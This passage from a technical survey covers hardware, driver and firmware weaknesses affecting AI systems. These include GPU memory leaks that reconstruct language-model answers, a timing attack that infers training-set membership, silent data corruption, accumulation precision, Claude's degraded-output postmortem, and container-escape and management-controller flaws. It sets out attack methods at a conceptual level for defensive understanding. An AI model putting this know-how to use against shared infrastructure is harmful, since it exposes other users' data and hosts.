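A processor also predicts where a jump will land, using a record of earlier destinations. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the VUSec research group at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, describes how these predictions can go wrong when the code at a recorded destination changes. Just-in-time compilers, which translate a script or filter into machine code while it runs, often delete old code and write new code in the same place. The processor ensures that it ends up executing the new code, but it may not erase the old destination from its record. It may then jump speculatively into the middle of the new code, past a safety check, or into bytes that the compiler meant as data.

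VUSec used this against the Linux kernel, which compiles small filter programs supplied by ordinary users. On recent Intel chips with all the enabled defences in place, the attack read only 8 bytes a second, but the researchers still extracted the scrambled form of the administrator's password by following the kernel's own records to it. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, every Intel, AMD and Arm processor the group evaluated was affected. The evidence is weaker outside Linux. In Firefox, the group has a proof of concept and an estimated rate of tens of bytes a second. In Oracle's GraalVM, the engine's routine cleanup erased the old destinations before an attack could use them.

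The hardware makers answered that their chips already have a command for erasing predictions and that software should use it. PyTorch's developers had taken a similar position on the vLLM flaw. Linux developers added the command in July 2026, two months before the problem became public.

A chip maker can also be wrong about which of its products have a known flaw. In July 2025 AMD disclosed two "transient scheduler attacks" on its server processors, which may let one program infer the data of another on the same core. AMD had said that its newer Zen 5 designs were not vulnerable, so administrators who relied on that statement had no reason to protect those chips against the two attacks. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD has corrected the statement. Its Zen 5 server chips, code-named Turin, have both flaws in a somewhat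 different form, along with a third that may expose data in the cache closest to the core.

When Google issued its warning in November 2026, it had already blocked attacks between its customers' virtual machines and between those machines and the host, but attacks between programs inside one virtual machine were still possible. To stop them, a customer must install a patch from the maker of the operating system and then stop and start the virtual machine, because restarting it from inside does not pass on the new information about the processor. On 12 November, the patch for the third flaw had reached only the unstable branch of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Google rates the problem as medium, and neither company reports any attack that used it.

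The affected machines include Google's G4 series, which combines these processors with NVIDIA GPUs. A flaw in the host processor matters there because a user's text passes through it twice. The inference server receives the prompt in main memory, turns it into numbers and sends them to the GPU. The results return to main memory, where the server turns them into text. The host also handles the keys that encrypt the user's connection. Even perfect isolation on the GPU would not protect the text and keys on the host. However, an attacker needs to run code on the same host, and for the AMD flaws on the same core. A provider that runs only its own software on its GPU servers is therefore much less exposed than one that rents out parts of a machine.

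### Language-model answers left in GPU memory

On many GPUs, an attacker could read another program's data directly instead of inferring it from timing. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm did not clear local memory between programs. Local memory is the OpenCL programming standard's name for the fast, programmer-controlled storage in each processing unit, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. A program that read this memory before writing to it could receive data left by the previous program, even if the two belonged to different users.

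The 84 processing units on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop card, have 64 KB of memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total. A listening program could collect all of it each time it ran. The researchers used one against a language model with 7 billion parameters, which works through 33 layers in turn, and collected about 181 MB per query.

An attacker can reconstruct the model's answer from a tiny part of this. The last layer of a language model computes

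z = Wh,

where h is a list of numbers representing the text so far, W is a fixed matrix of weights, and the largest entries of z mark the likeliest next words. In the model they attacked, W took up 128 MB, too much to capture, but h took up only 4 KB and fitted into local memory. The weights that leaked from other layers were enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The attacker could then download W and do the multiplication. Repeating this for every word gave a readable copy of the answer, with some words missing, doubled or replaced by similar ones.

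For the demonstration, the researchers modified the victim program, llama.cpp, which is open-source software for running language models. Its own multiplication routine stored partial results in local memory, so they replaced it with a more conventional one that stores h there. They say further algebra would have recovered the answer from the original version too, which is plausible, but they did not show it. The attack program must run on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Trail of Bits saw the leak on multi-user Linux servers, including between containers, which operators use to keep applications apart. The company thought large cloud providers were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in this way, but could not confirm this from their documentation.

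The team tested 11 devices from seven makers. The makers' positions differed a good deal when the flaw became public in January 2024.

| Maker | Position in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| AMD | Devices still vulnerable, repairs under study |
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad no longer leaked, but an M2 MacBook Air still did |
| Qualcomm | New firmware for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the tested device, but Google found one on others; fix released in December 2023 |
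| NVIDIA and Arm | Both said their devices were not affected |
| Intel | No reply; no leak in the tests |

Academic researchers had already reported leaks of this kind on NVIDIA's GPUs. Trail of Bits suspects that NVIDIA fixed them before these tests, which may explain its good result.

AMD eventually responded with an operating mode, described in *GPU Memory Leaks*, that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears registers between them. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, an AMD notice about leftover image data in registers, describes a mode in the same words and adds that it is off by default. Many owners of the affected cards presumably still run without it.

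A driver that wipes memory between programs can easily do it too late. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD cards cleared local memory after a program had finished, but it used a second GPU program to do so, and a listener waiting in the queue could run between the two. The wipe also has to reach every place where data can remain. The AMD clearing code described in Phoronix's *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs* covers local memory and two kinds of registers. A GPU's main memory has to be handled separately, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, records a flaw that let another program read data left there.

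### What the programming standards promised

OpenCL and Vulkan, another programming standard for GPUs, both come from the Khronos Group, an industry body. Neither was meant to let local memory carry data from one program to the next. If a program reads this memory before writing to it, the result is undefined behaviour, meaning the standard doesn't guarantee what the program will read. This is a reasonable warning to programmers not to rely on those values, but it doesn't make clear to the owner of the earlier data that someone else may be able to read it.

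If an operating system guarantees that one process cannot read another's memory, the published Vulkan specification requires implementations to preserve that guarantee. Trail of Bits concluded that several platforms clearly violated this rule. LeftoverLocals therefore differs from Spectre, in which processors did everything their manuals required. Trail of Bits knew of no portable set of tests that would have checked a GPU for even a simple leak.

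GCVE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), lists the affected products as OpenCL and Vulkan, although GPUs that implemented these standards differed in whether they leaked data. Someone who looks up a graphics card by name could easily miss the entry.

### A power-saving feature that reveals training data

LeftoverLocals exposes data that a program has just used. GATEBLEED, an attack developed by researchers at North Carolina State University, aims to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set, which may not be on the machine. It targets AMX, a matrix multiplication unit that Intel has built into its Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. The chip switches off parts of AMX when they are idle, so the next multiplication can be delayed by up to 20,000 clock cycles while they power up.

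This delay leaks information when a model's use of AMX depends on its input. Some models stop after only a few layers once their confidence in an answer is high enough. Confidence tends to be higher for examples from the training data, so the model stops early more often on these examples and leaves AMX idle sooner. An attacker submits an example to the model and runs a small program on the same processor that times a multiplication of its own. A slow result suggests that AMX had gone idle, which makes it more likely that the example was in the training data. The attacker needs no special permissions and does not have to see the model's answer.

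NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* reports that the attack on a transformer, the usual design for language models, correctly judged whether an example was in the training set 81% of the time. Of the examples it labelled as training data, 89% really were (a precision of 0.89). The researchers also attacked mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to one or a few of several specialised subnetworks called experts, and identified the chosen expert every time.

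The attack's precision would be much lower if few of the examples tested came from the training set. If half of the test examples came from the training set, as is common in such experiments, the two figures imply that the attack flags about 71% of training examples and about 9% of the others. Among 10,000 documents of which 100 were in the training set, it would then flag about 71 of those 100 and more than 850 of the rest. NC State suggests that someone could use the attack to show that a company had trained on data it had no right to use. One flagged document would be weak evidence, but a high rate of flags across a publisher's whole archive would be stronger.

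*GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) describes AMX's power switching as undocumented. A second summary from the same group, *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), attributes the leak to a power optimisation rather than a bug. As with Spectre, the chip computes the right answer and leaks information only through the time it takes. Most chip makers switch off idle parts in some form, so similar leaks may well exist elsewhere, but these experiments were on AMX and do not show one on the GPUs that run most large models.

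### What each remedy costs and leaves open

**Clearing memory** stops one program from reading data left by another, as long as the wipe is complete and nothing can run before it. The wipe takes time whenever the GPU switches programs, and AMD's version also loses the speed gained from running programs side by side. Users of an unpatched GPU can add the wipe to their own programs, but compilers tend to remove it as useless work, and much GPU code is in libraries that users cannot easily change. WebGPU, the standard that gives web pages access to the GPU, sets local memory to known values and checks every access to it. This blocked the leak in tests on vulnerable devices but slowed programs considerably.

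Clearing local memory, even perfectly, does little to prevent leaks through timing. Programs that run on a GPU at the same time share a cache and the connections to memory, and one program's traffic can delay another's. The Toronto group used similar delays between its own reads to map a card's memory for Rowhammer. In principle, a program could also use them to learn something about another program's reads.

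**Flushing** erases the processor's record of past jumps, so old predictions cannot steer new code. It works well against Branch Target Reuse. Linux now flushes the record on all cores when a filter reuses memory that held an earlier filter, and it avoids such reuse where it can, so it seldom has to flush. Kocher and colleagues put the slowdown from broader protection against poisoned jump predictions at anything from a few per cent to a factor of four or more, depending on the chip and on how much software is covered. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns* reports that flushing would probably work for Firefox but would slow the machine down. Mozilla chose to work on separating websites instead.

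Clearing the processor's record of past jumps also does not stop the attack in the list example, where the processor wrongly predicts the outcome of a check. A compiler can stop it by inserting an instruction such as LFENCE after every check, but this effectively switches prediction off and makes programs much slower. Microsoft's compiler inserted the instruction only where it recognised a dangerous pattern, and it missed many vulnerable pieces of code.

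**Partitioning** gives each program its own share of a resource. Separate page tables stop Meltdown. Google's Chrome browser runs each website in a separate process, so a malicious script can steal only its own site's data. Some products divide a GPU physically among virtual machines, so no two customers use the same local memory. However, one customer cannot use capacity that another has left idle. Partitioning also protects only the resources it divides, so two halves of a GPU with separate processing units may still leak data through the timing of a shared cache or memory controller. Customers can seldom find out from public documents exactly which parts are shared.

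Renting a whole machine prevents every leak that depends on a stranger's code running beside the victim's. It is the only remedy here that doesn't require knowing about the flaw, so it also works against flaws nobody has found yet. However, the customer has to pay for the whole machine even if they use little of it. Large AI companies often already run their own models on machines they don't share.

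A dedicated machine still answers requests from many people, and someone who can only send requests can time the replies. NC State lists remote timing among the risks of GATEBLEED, and caches of earlier prompts can leak information in a similar way when customers share an inference server. Preventing these leaks by separation alone would require a separate copy of the model for each customer, which for a large model means dedicating several accelerators to each one. The alternative is to make every reply take as long as the slowest, whatever the data.

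## Wrong or unstable results from working hardware

A computer can give unexpected results even when nobody is attacking it. Some chips are defective and don't meet their specification. In other cases the specification leaves something open, such as the order in which a chip adds numbers, and users assume behavior that the maker never promised. Replacing a chip can fix a defect, but it doesn't remove variation that the specification allows. The two are often hard to tell apart because both may appear only as a number slightly different from what the user expected.

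### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error. Suppose the adder in one processor core always loses the carry from the third binary digit to the fourth. The core gets 5 + 2 right, because that sum has no carries, and 3 + 1 right, because its carries stop at the third digit. But it always gives 1 for 6 + 3, and the program continues with that result, while the core next to it would have given 9. Error-correcting memory doesn't help, because it only checks that stored bits stay the same, and the core sends it the wrong bits to store.

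Real defects can be harder to catch than this one. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause of silent corruption in large training runs is a latent defect that affects results only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent GPU faults that appear intermittently, depending on the chip's operating conditions. A chip can therefore pass its factory tests and start to miscalculate later.

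Engineers at Google and Meta separately reported such processors in their own data centres in 2021. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about how computer systems recover from crashes, puts Meta's rate at about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a training run on 16,384 GPUs, with eight per machine, would include about two affected machines on average and have an 87% chance of including at least one. These estimates are rough because Meta's figure describes its fleet in general.

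According to the same paper, silent corruption can be expected every one to two weeks in a large AI training run. Failures that stop the program are far more common. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Operators can recover from an interruption by reloading the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, but after a silent error the next checkpoint contains the damage.

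The damage from silent data corruption varies. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied faults in the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Corruption can look like harmless rounding noise, or it can cause invalid values that spread through the model, brief spikes in the training error, or weights that stay off course. The researchers built a detector for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest training step whenever it flagged one, which largely undid the harm. However, a core that always gets 6 + 3 wrong would repeat its mistake, so the step would have to run on another chip. The study also covered only small models; the largest Llama 3 model is about 300 times the size of the largest one tested.

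Many experiments use software to imitate hardware faults, corrupting values in an assumed pattern such as one flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) instead simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU, using three million simulator-hours. Some of the resulting corruptions flipped several bits, and errors were correlated across threads that run in step. Experiments that flip one bit at a time may therefore misjudge the harm these faults cause.

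Detailed public evidence from real training runs is recent. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found no earlier public work that examined in detail how real faults affect language-model training. Operators now also look for corruption during training. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites a study of such detection that covers 35 million GPU hours. It also cites SpareTrain, which does work twice so that comparing the results can reveal a fault, and is designed to keep the overhead low.

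### Sums that lose their small terms

A chip without any defect can also add less accurately than its users expect. Much of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum of products. NVIDIA's chips compute these sums in special circuits called tensor cores. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which save time and memory. A sum of thousands of FP8 products needs more bits than each product does, so programs commonly keep the running total in a 32-bit format, FP32, which has 24 significant bits.

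The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the tensor cores of NVIDIA's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. The H800 belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100. For the Hopper instruction involved, NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 8.8* specifies accumulation with "at least single precision" (FP32) when the result is a 32-bit number. It gives separate rules for two other number formats but none for FP8, so a reader would naturally apply the general rule to FP8.

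The tensor core adds up to 32 products and the running total at once. It first shifts them to align their binary points with that of the largest, then cuts off any digits too far to the right. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, located the cut by adding a tiny number to 1 and increasing it until the result changed. The H100 and H200 keep 13 binary digits after the point. DeepSeek's figure of 14 also counts the digit before the point.

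For example, the chip might add 4,096 products, the first equal to 1 and the rest each equal to 2^−14, or about 0.00006. In binary, 2^−14 has its only 1 in the fourteenth place after the point, just past the last place the chip keeps. The chip therefore computes 1 + 2^−14 as 1. It drops every later product in the same way, so the total stays at 1. The correct sum is 1 + 4,095 × 2^−14, or about 1.24994.

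DeepSeek worked around this by copying the partial total out of the tensor core after every 128 products, adding it to an FP32 total elsewhere on the chip, and starting the next group from zero. The first group in the example still gives 1. But the other 31 groups contain only small numbers, so none is cut off, and each group gives 128 × 2^−14 = 2^−7, or 0.0078125. The total is now 1 + 31 × 0.0078125 ≈ 1.24219.

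| Method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1.24994 | none |
| Hopper, one running total | 1 | 20% |
| Hopper, partial total moved out every 128 products | 1.24219 | 0.6% |
| B200, one running total | 1.24994 | none |

The example exaggerates the usual loss. When DeepSeek multiplied random matrices with sums of the same length, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. Shorter groups would lose less but slow the chip, and DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest group length that didn't add much overhead. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that, in trials on two smaller models, FP8 training with the more precise sums lost under 0.25% in accuracy compared with a 16-bit format. In the paper, DeepSeek also asked chip makers to keep totals in FP32 or offer a choice of precision.

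NVIDIA's next generation of data-centre chips, Blackwell, keeps more places after the point. Khattak and Mikaitis measured 25 on the B200, enough to get the example exactly right. They also found that an H100 can multiply FP8 numbers more precisely than DeepSeek's method suggests. If a program uses an older type of instruction, the chip converts the numbers to 16 bits and adds them in circuits that keep 25 places. The precision of the same multiplication on the same chip can therefore depend on which instruction the program uses.

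NVIDIA has also changed its documentation. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), version 9.4 of NVIDIA's manual gives the precision of Hopper's FP8 sums as between half and single. A chip that departed from a plain reading of version 8.8 therefore conforms to version 9.4 without any change to its circuits. Chips of the Ada generation also keep 13 places, which still conflicts with NVIDIA's promise of at least single precision for the instruction they use. The manual gives no precision for the B200's new instructions.

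This gap affects people who use AI chips for scientific computing. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* describes a method for building very precise matrix products from many low-precision ones. The method is exact only if the chip can add whole numbers up to about 16.8 million (2^24) without rounding. The product would be wrong on Hopper. On the B200, the method passed a test that pushed every running total to that limit, but the author did not run the test on the related B300. Programmers who used Intel's LFENCE instruction were in the same position before Intel revised its definition.

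### The faults that degraded Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic at first could not distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

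| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | From 5 August; Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| A compiler fault on TPUs | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic withdrew the change in stages on 4 and 12 September | Likely words went missing from the choice in Haiku 3.5, and possibly in some use of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

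The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

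**The compiler fault** had a longer history. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random from the more likely ones. Anthropic's software computed these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. The TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, so by default the compiler, XLA, may convert some steps to 32 bits to save time.

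Extra precision in one step can cause errors in the next. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.301. In bf16 this becomes 0.30078, the nearest value the format can hold. If one step records the highest probability as 0.301 in 32 bits, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the most likely token is dropped. Anthropic saw a mismatch of this general kind drop the most likely token in December 2024 and added a workaround.

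In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens quickly, and the method's small inaccuracies should have affected only very unlikely tokens. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled version returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most likely token.

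Anthropic concluded that the mismatch it had treated as a bug in December was expected behaviour of the compiler's precision setting. The approximate method's failure was a defect, because imprecision was acceptable only for unlikely tokens and the method lost the most likely one. Both produced the same symptom, so a customer could not have distinguished them by looking at the answers.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so the faults barely affected benchmark scores. The company also releases changes to small groups of users first, but this did not expose the faults either. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

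The engineers first saw the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5. User reports then led them to Opus 3. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution. They reduced the problem to a short program that gave correct results on a CPU and wrong ones on a TPU, and sent it to the compiler's developers. Meanwhile, they switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, which now slowed the models much less than it once had, and ran some steps at 32-bit precision.

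Anthropic now also checks for unexpected characters before a release, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. On 12 September, Anthropic told users in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had deployed fixes for every fault and saw no continuing problems. But according to the postmortem, the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's cloud service until 18 September.

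### Eighty answers to one prompt

Even without any such fault, a model can give different answers to the same prompt when it is set to give only one. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so a repeated prompt should give the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

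Results for the same request vary mainly with the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Another common explanation is that a GPU's many threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time.

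Batch size can affect results because it can change how a program groups the terms of a sum, and rounding makes the sum depend on that grouping. For example, a calculator that keeps three significant digits and drops the rest would store 1,230 + 6 as 1,230, and adding another 6 would again leave 1,230. If it added the two 6s first, it would get 1,230 + 12 = 1,242 and store 1,240.

With many requests in a batch, each of the GPU's processing units can work out whole sums by itself. With few requests, some units would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several units and add their partial totals at the end. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which can change the last digits of the result. When two tokens are nearly tied, that tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and every later token builds on that choice. The number of requests in a batch depends on how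 busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. Other customers' traffic can therefore affect a customer's output, even though no text passes between customers.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix makes the server slower. On one GPU with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary vLLM server, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The company had not put much effort into optimising it, so a faster version may be possible.

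Identical arithmetic also helped in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. If their rounding differs, the second program is in effect training a slightly different model from the one that answered. In the company's experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this difference. It ran smoothly when the two programs produced bit-for-bit identical results, though a standard statistical correction also worked.

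The 80 answers are not evidence of a defective chip. NVIDIA's manual leaves the order of addition and the rounding "unspecified" for the Hopper matrix instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis found that NVIDIA's older V100 can add the same two tiny numbers to 2.25 and get different totals depending on whether the 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5 or 1 × 2.25. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 adds four products at once, the A100 eight and the H100 sixteen, so moving a model to a newer chip can also change its answers.

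Permitted variation also makes real defects harder to find. An operator can check a suspect GPU by repeating its work on another one and comparing the results, but a mismatch proves little if two healthy GPUs can produce different results. If the software uses slower routines that fix the order of every addition, two chips of the same model should produce identical results, and any difference indicates a fault.

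## Firmware, drivers and undocumented registers

An operator can check a GPU's arithmetic by repeating the work on a second GPU. The code that starts and manages the hardware is much harder to check. It often runs before the operating system and may be able to reach all of the machine's memory. Because the operating system depends on this code, its own defences do little against a flaw in that code.

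A good example is the baseboard management controller, a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. According to Moore's *Lights Out* (2026), the controller has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux, and it starts as soon as the server has mains power, before any of the server's other firmware. On one generation of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers, the controller can read and write a 16 MB window of main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a locked server.

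Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks leaves the controller's firmware untouched. Even a firmware update may not remove an implant, because the owner relies on the controller to report which version it is running. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place.

Many owners do not update their firmware. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service that still had the password printed on their factory label, and only 269 of them ran HPE's last firmware version. This is not a fair sample, since these owners had not changed the password either.

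Even large customers may not get to see firmware source code. To examine a management firmware package that many data-centre servers use, NVIDIA's security team had to reconstruct how it worked from a device image. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and, to see how serious they were, wrote nine working exploits.

### The iPhone registers that no list contained

Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign against iPhones, depended on undocumented registers in Apple's chips. Such a register is a small storage slot that the CPU uses to control another device. It has an address, as memory does, and a program commands the device by writing to that address.

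The attack began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing its owner anything. Several software flaws then let the attackers read and write all of the phone's physical memory. On recent iPhones they still didn't have full control, because a hardware-based protection guards the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory, including the page tables.

Kaspersky researchers Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) found that the attack wrote data, a destination address and a short check value to the unknown registers. The hardware then wrote the data to that address, bypassing the protection. The attackers used this mainly to change page-table entries, which the most serious Rowhammer attacks on GPUs also target.

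Apple's firmware contains a file that lists the address ranges of the chip's devices, but most of the registers used in the attack were missing from it. The researchers also searched Apple's published source code, the kernel, the boot code and the firmware of the chip's smaller processors, and found no reference to these registers. Three pieces of evidence suggested that the registers belonged to the small processor that manages the GPU. Their addresses were close to that processor's known ones, the attack started by writing to the GPU's power control, and the processor crashed when the researchers tried using the registers. One group of registers turned out to be a debugging block for that processor. Apple's file lists the equivalent blocks for the main CPU's cores but not this one.

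The purpose of the other group is less certain. Kaspersky first thought the check value was a secret hash that kept outsiders from using a debugging function. A 20-bit hash would have given little protection, because it has only about a million possible values. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the value as an error-correcting code, related to the Hamming code used in ECC memory. Its size fits this reading, because the hardware expected ten check bits for every 32 bytes (256 bits), exactly the number a code needs to correct one flipped bit and detect two.

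A cache can store such check bits beside its data, so anyone who writes to it directly has to supply them. Larin and colleagues concluded that the function gives direct access to a cache, and an engineer might well need that access for testing. When they tried to use the function to overwrite the kernel's code, they succeeded only once, and they took this instability as further evidence that it accesses a cache.

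Nobody outside the campaign has explained how the attackers learned of the function. They could have worked out the error-correcting code by trial and error, but they also needed to know that the function existed, where its registers were and in what order to use them. Apple may have revealed this by accident in an early firmware or source code release. It is also unclear whether Apple or a supplier designed the function. Some people suspect a deliberate back door. The error-correcting code is mild evidence against that, since a test function would need one, but someone with inside knowledge could still have passed the details on.

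After Kaspersky (2023) told Apple about the attack, Apple blocked access to the registers in iOS 16.6, released in July 2023. Because Apple could not remove the registers from chips it had already sold (the A12 to the A16), it added their addresses to a list that the kernel checks before it lets software use a physical address. The other entries have descriptive names, but Apple gave these ones obscure labels, so the fix did not reveal what the registers were for.

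### How a container gets a GPU

Most AI software runs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of the machine, but it still uses the host's kernel. By default it cannot use the host's GPU. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides this access, and Wiz, a cloud security company, describes how:

1. An operator asks to start a container from an image, which is the package of files.
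2. The container software creates the container's separate view of files and processes.
3. It then calls a helper from the toolkit. The helper runs on the host with full privileges and attaches the GPU and its driver libraries to the container.
4. The container software applies the remaining restrictions and starts the program.

During step 3, a program with full control of the host works among files that the image's author chose, while some restrictions are not yet in force. Many AI cloud services let customers bring their own images, so that author may be an attacker.

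Wiz read the toolkit's source code and found a timing flaw in this step, CVE-2024-0132. An image may contain its own copies of certain CUDA libraries so that newer programs can run with an older driver. The helper looked for these copies and attached them at a second place inside the container. It checked every file path at the beginning and used the paths later. In between, one of the helper's own steps could rearrange the container's folders, so a path that had passed the check could then lead out of the container to the host's files.

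The attacker could at first only read those files, but the read-only restriction did not apply to the channels among them that programs use to control the container software. The attacker could use these channels to start a new container with full privileges and take over the host. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases it put a whole cluster shared by several customers at risk. It also affected gVisor, Google's stronger form of container isolation, because the toolkit attaches files from the host's side.

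NVIDIA's September 2024 fix was incomplete. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, explains that it blocked some misleading paths, but that an attacker could bypass it using folders shared between containers and careful timing. Version 1.17.4 closed this gap in its default configuration. According to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, the flaw returns if an operator turns on an optional feature that lets the toolkit use the container's own libraries.

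Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a third flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in code that supports the same convenience. The helper inherited the image's environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Some of these settings influence which code the program loads, so an image could make the helper run the image's own code with full control of the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. In versions before 1.17.5, it affected only a newer way of attaching GPUs. Yupeng had recommended this method as protection against the timing flaw.

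| Flaw | Public since | What the toolkit wrongly trusted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | File paths it had checked earlier | September 2024 update, incomplete |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same paths, despite the first fix | Version 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Settings that came with the image | Version 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Something it had checked earlier | Version 1.19.1 |

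The last entry is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) scores at 8.5. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) records that an IBM researcher had exploited the toolkit with a single bug at that hacking contest in May 2026, but no public source connects that bug to this entry.

All four flaws arose because privileged code trusted input from the less trusted side. GPUBreach exploited the same mistake one level down, where NVIDIA's driver trusted values that a compromised GPU could write. To repair the flaws, the helper should start with clean settings and act on the file it checked instead of looking the file up again. These principles are simple, but they are hard to apply consistently here because the helper's main function is to work on the container's files.

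### Management controllers in practice

CVE-2024-54085 is a flaw in MegaRAC, the management-controller firmware that the company AMI supplies to many server makers. Administrators must log in before sending commands to the controller over the network. Requests from the server's own operating system arrive over an internal connection, and the controller treats them as trusted.

The security company Eclypsium, which disclosed the flaw in March 2025, explains in *A Historic First* that the controller decided where a request came from by reading its headers, which are lines of text that the sender writes. Anyone who could reach the controller could therefore pose as the server and gain full administrative access without a password. They could then replace the firmware, make the server reboot endlessly, or damage the board by setting the voltage too high.

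AMI released patches in March 2025, and SecurityWeek lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the makers with affected products. On 25 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first flaw in a management controller to be added. CISA did not say who had used it, against whom or how often, so owners have little information to help them look for signs of an attack.

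A different weakness comes from the published standard for an older management protocol, IPMI 2.0. When someone tries to log in, the controller must send a value calculated from the account's password to prove that it has the password. It does this before the caller has proved anything, so a stranger can collect the value and test password guesses against it on another computer. Every controller that follows the standard does this, and no update can fix it without departing from the standard. Researchers documented the problem in 2013. In 2026 Moore found 24,129 controllers on the public internet that still sent the value, 59% of those that responded over this protocol. BTW Media reports that another team used the weakness to recover factory-set passwords for two recent servers at a GPU provider, which later fixed the exposure. The team did not log in.

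Moore's survey also measures unusually directly how much risk can come from unpublished flaws. It confirmed 123 findings in remote-management products, 23 of them critical or high in severity. Moore then counted the devices an attacker could exploit without a password, first through the already known flaws alone and then with the new ones included.

| Devices | Number scanned | Exploitable through known flaws | With the new findings |
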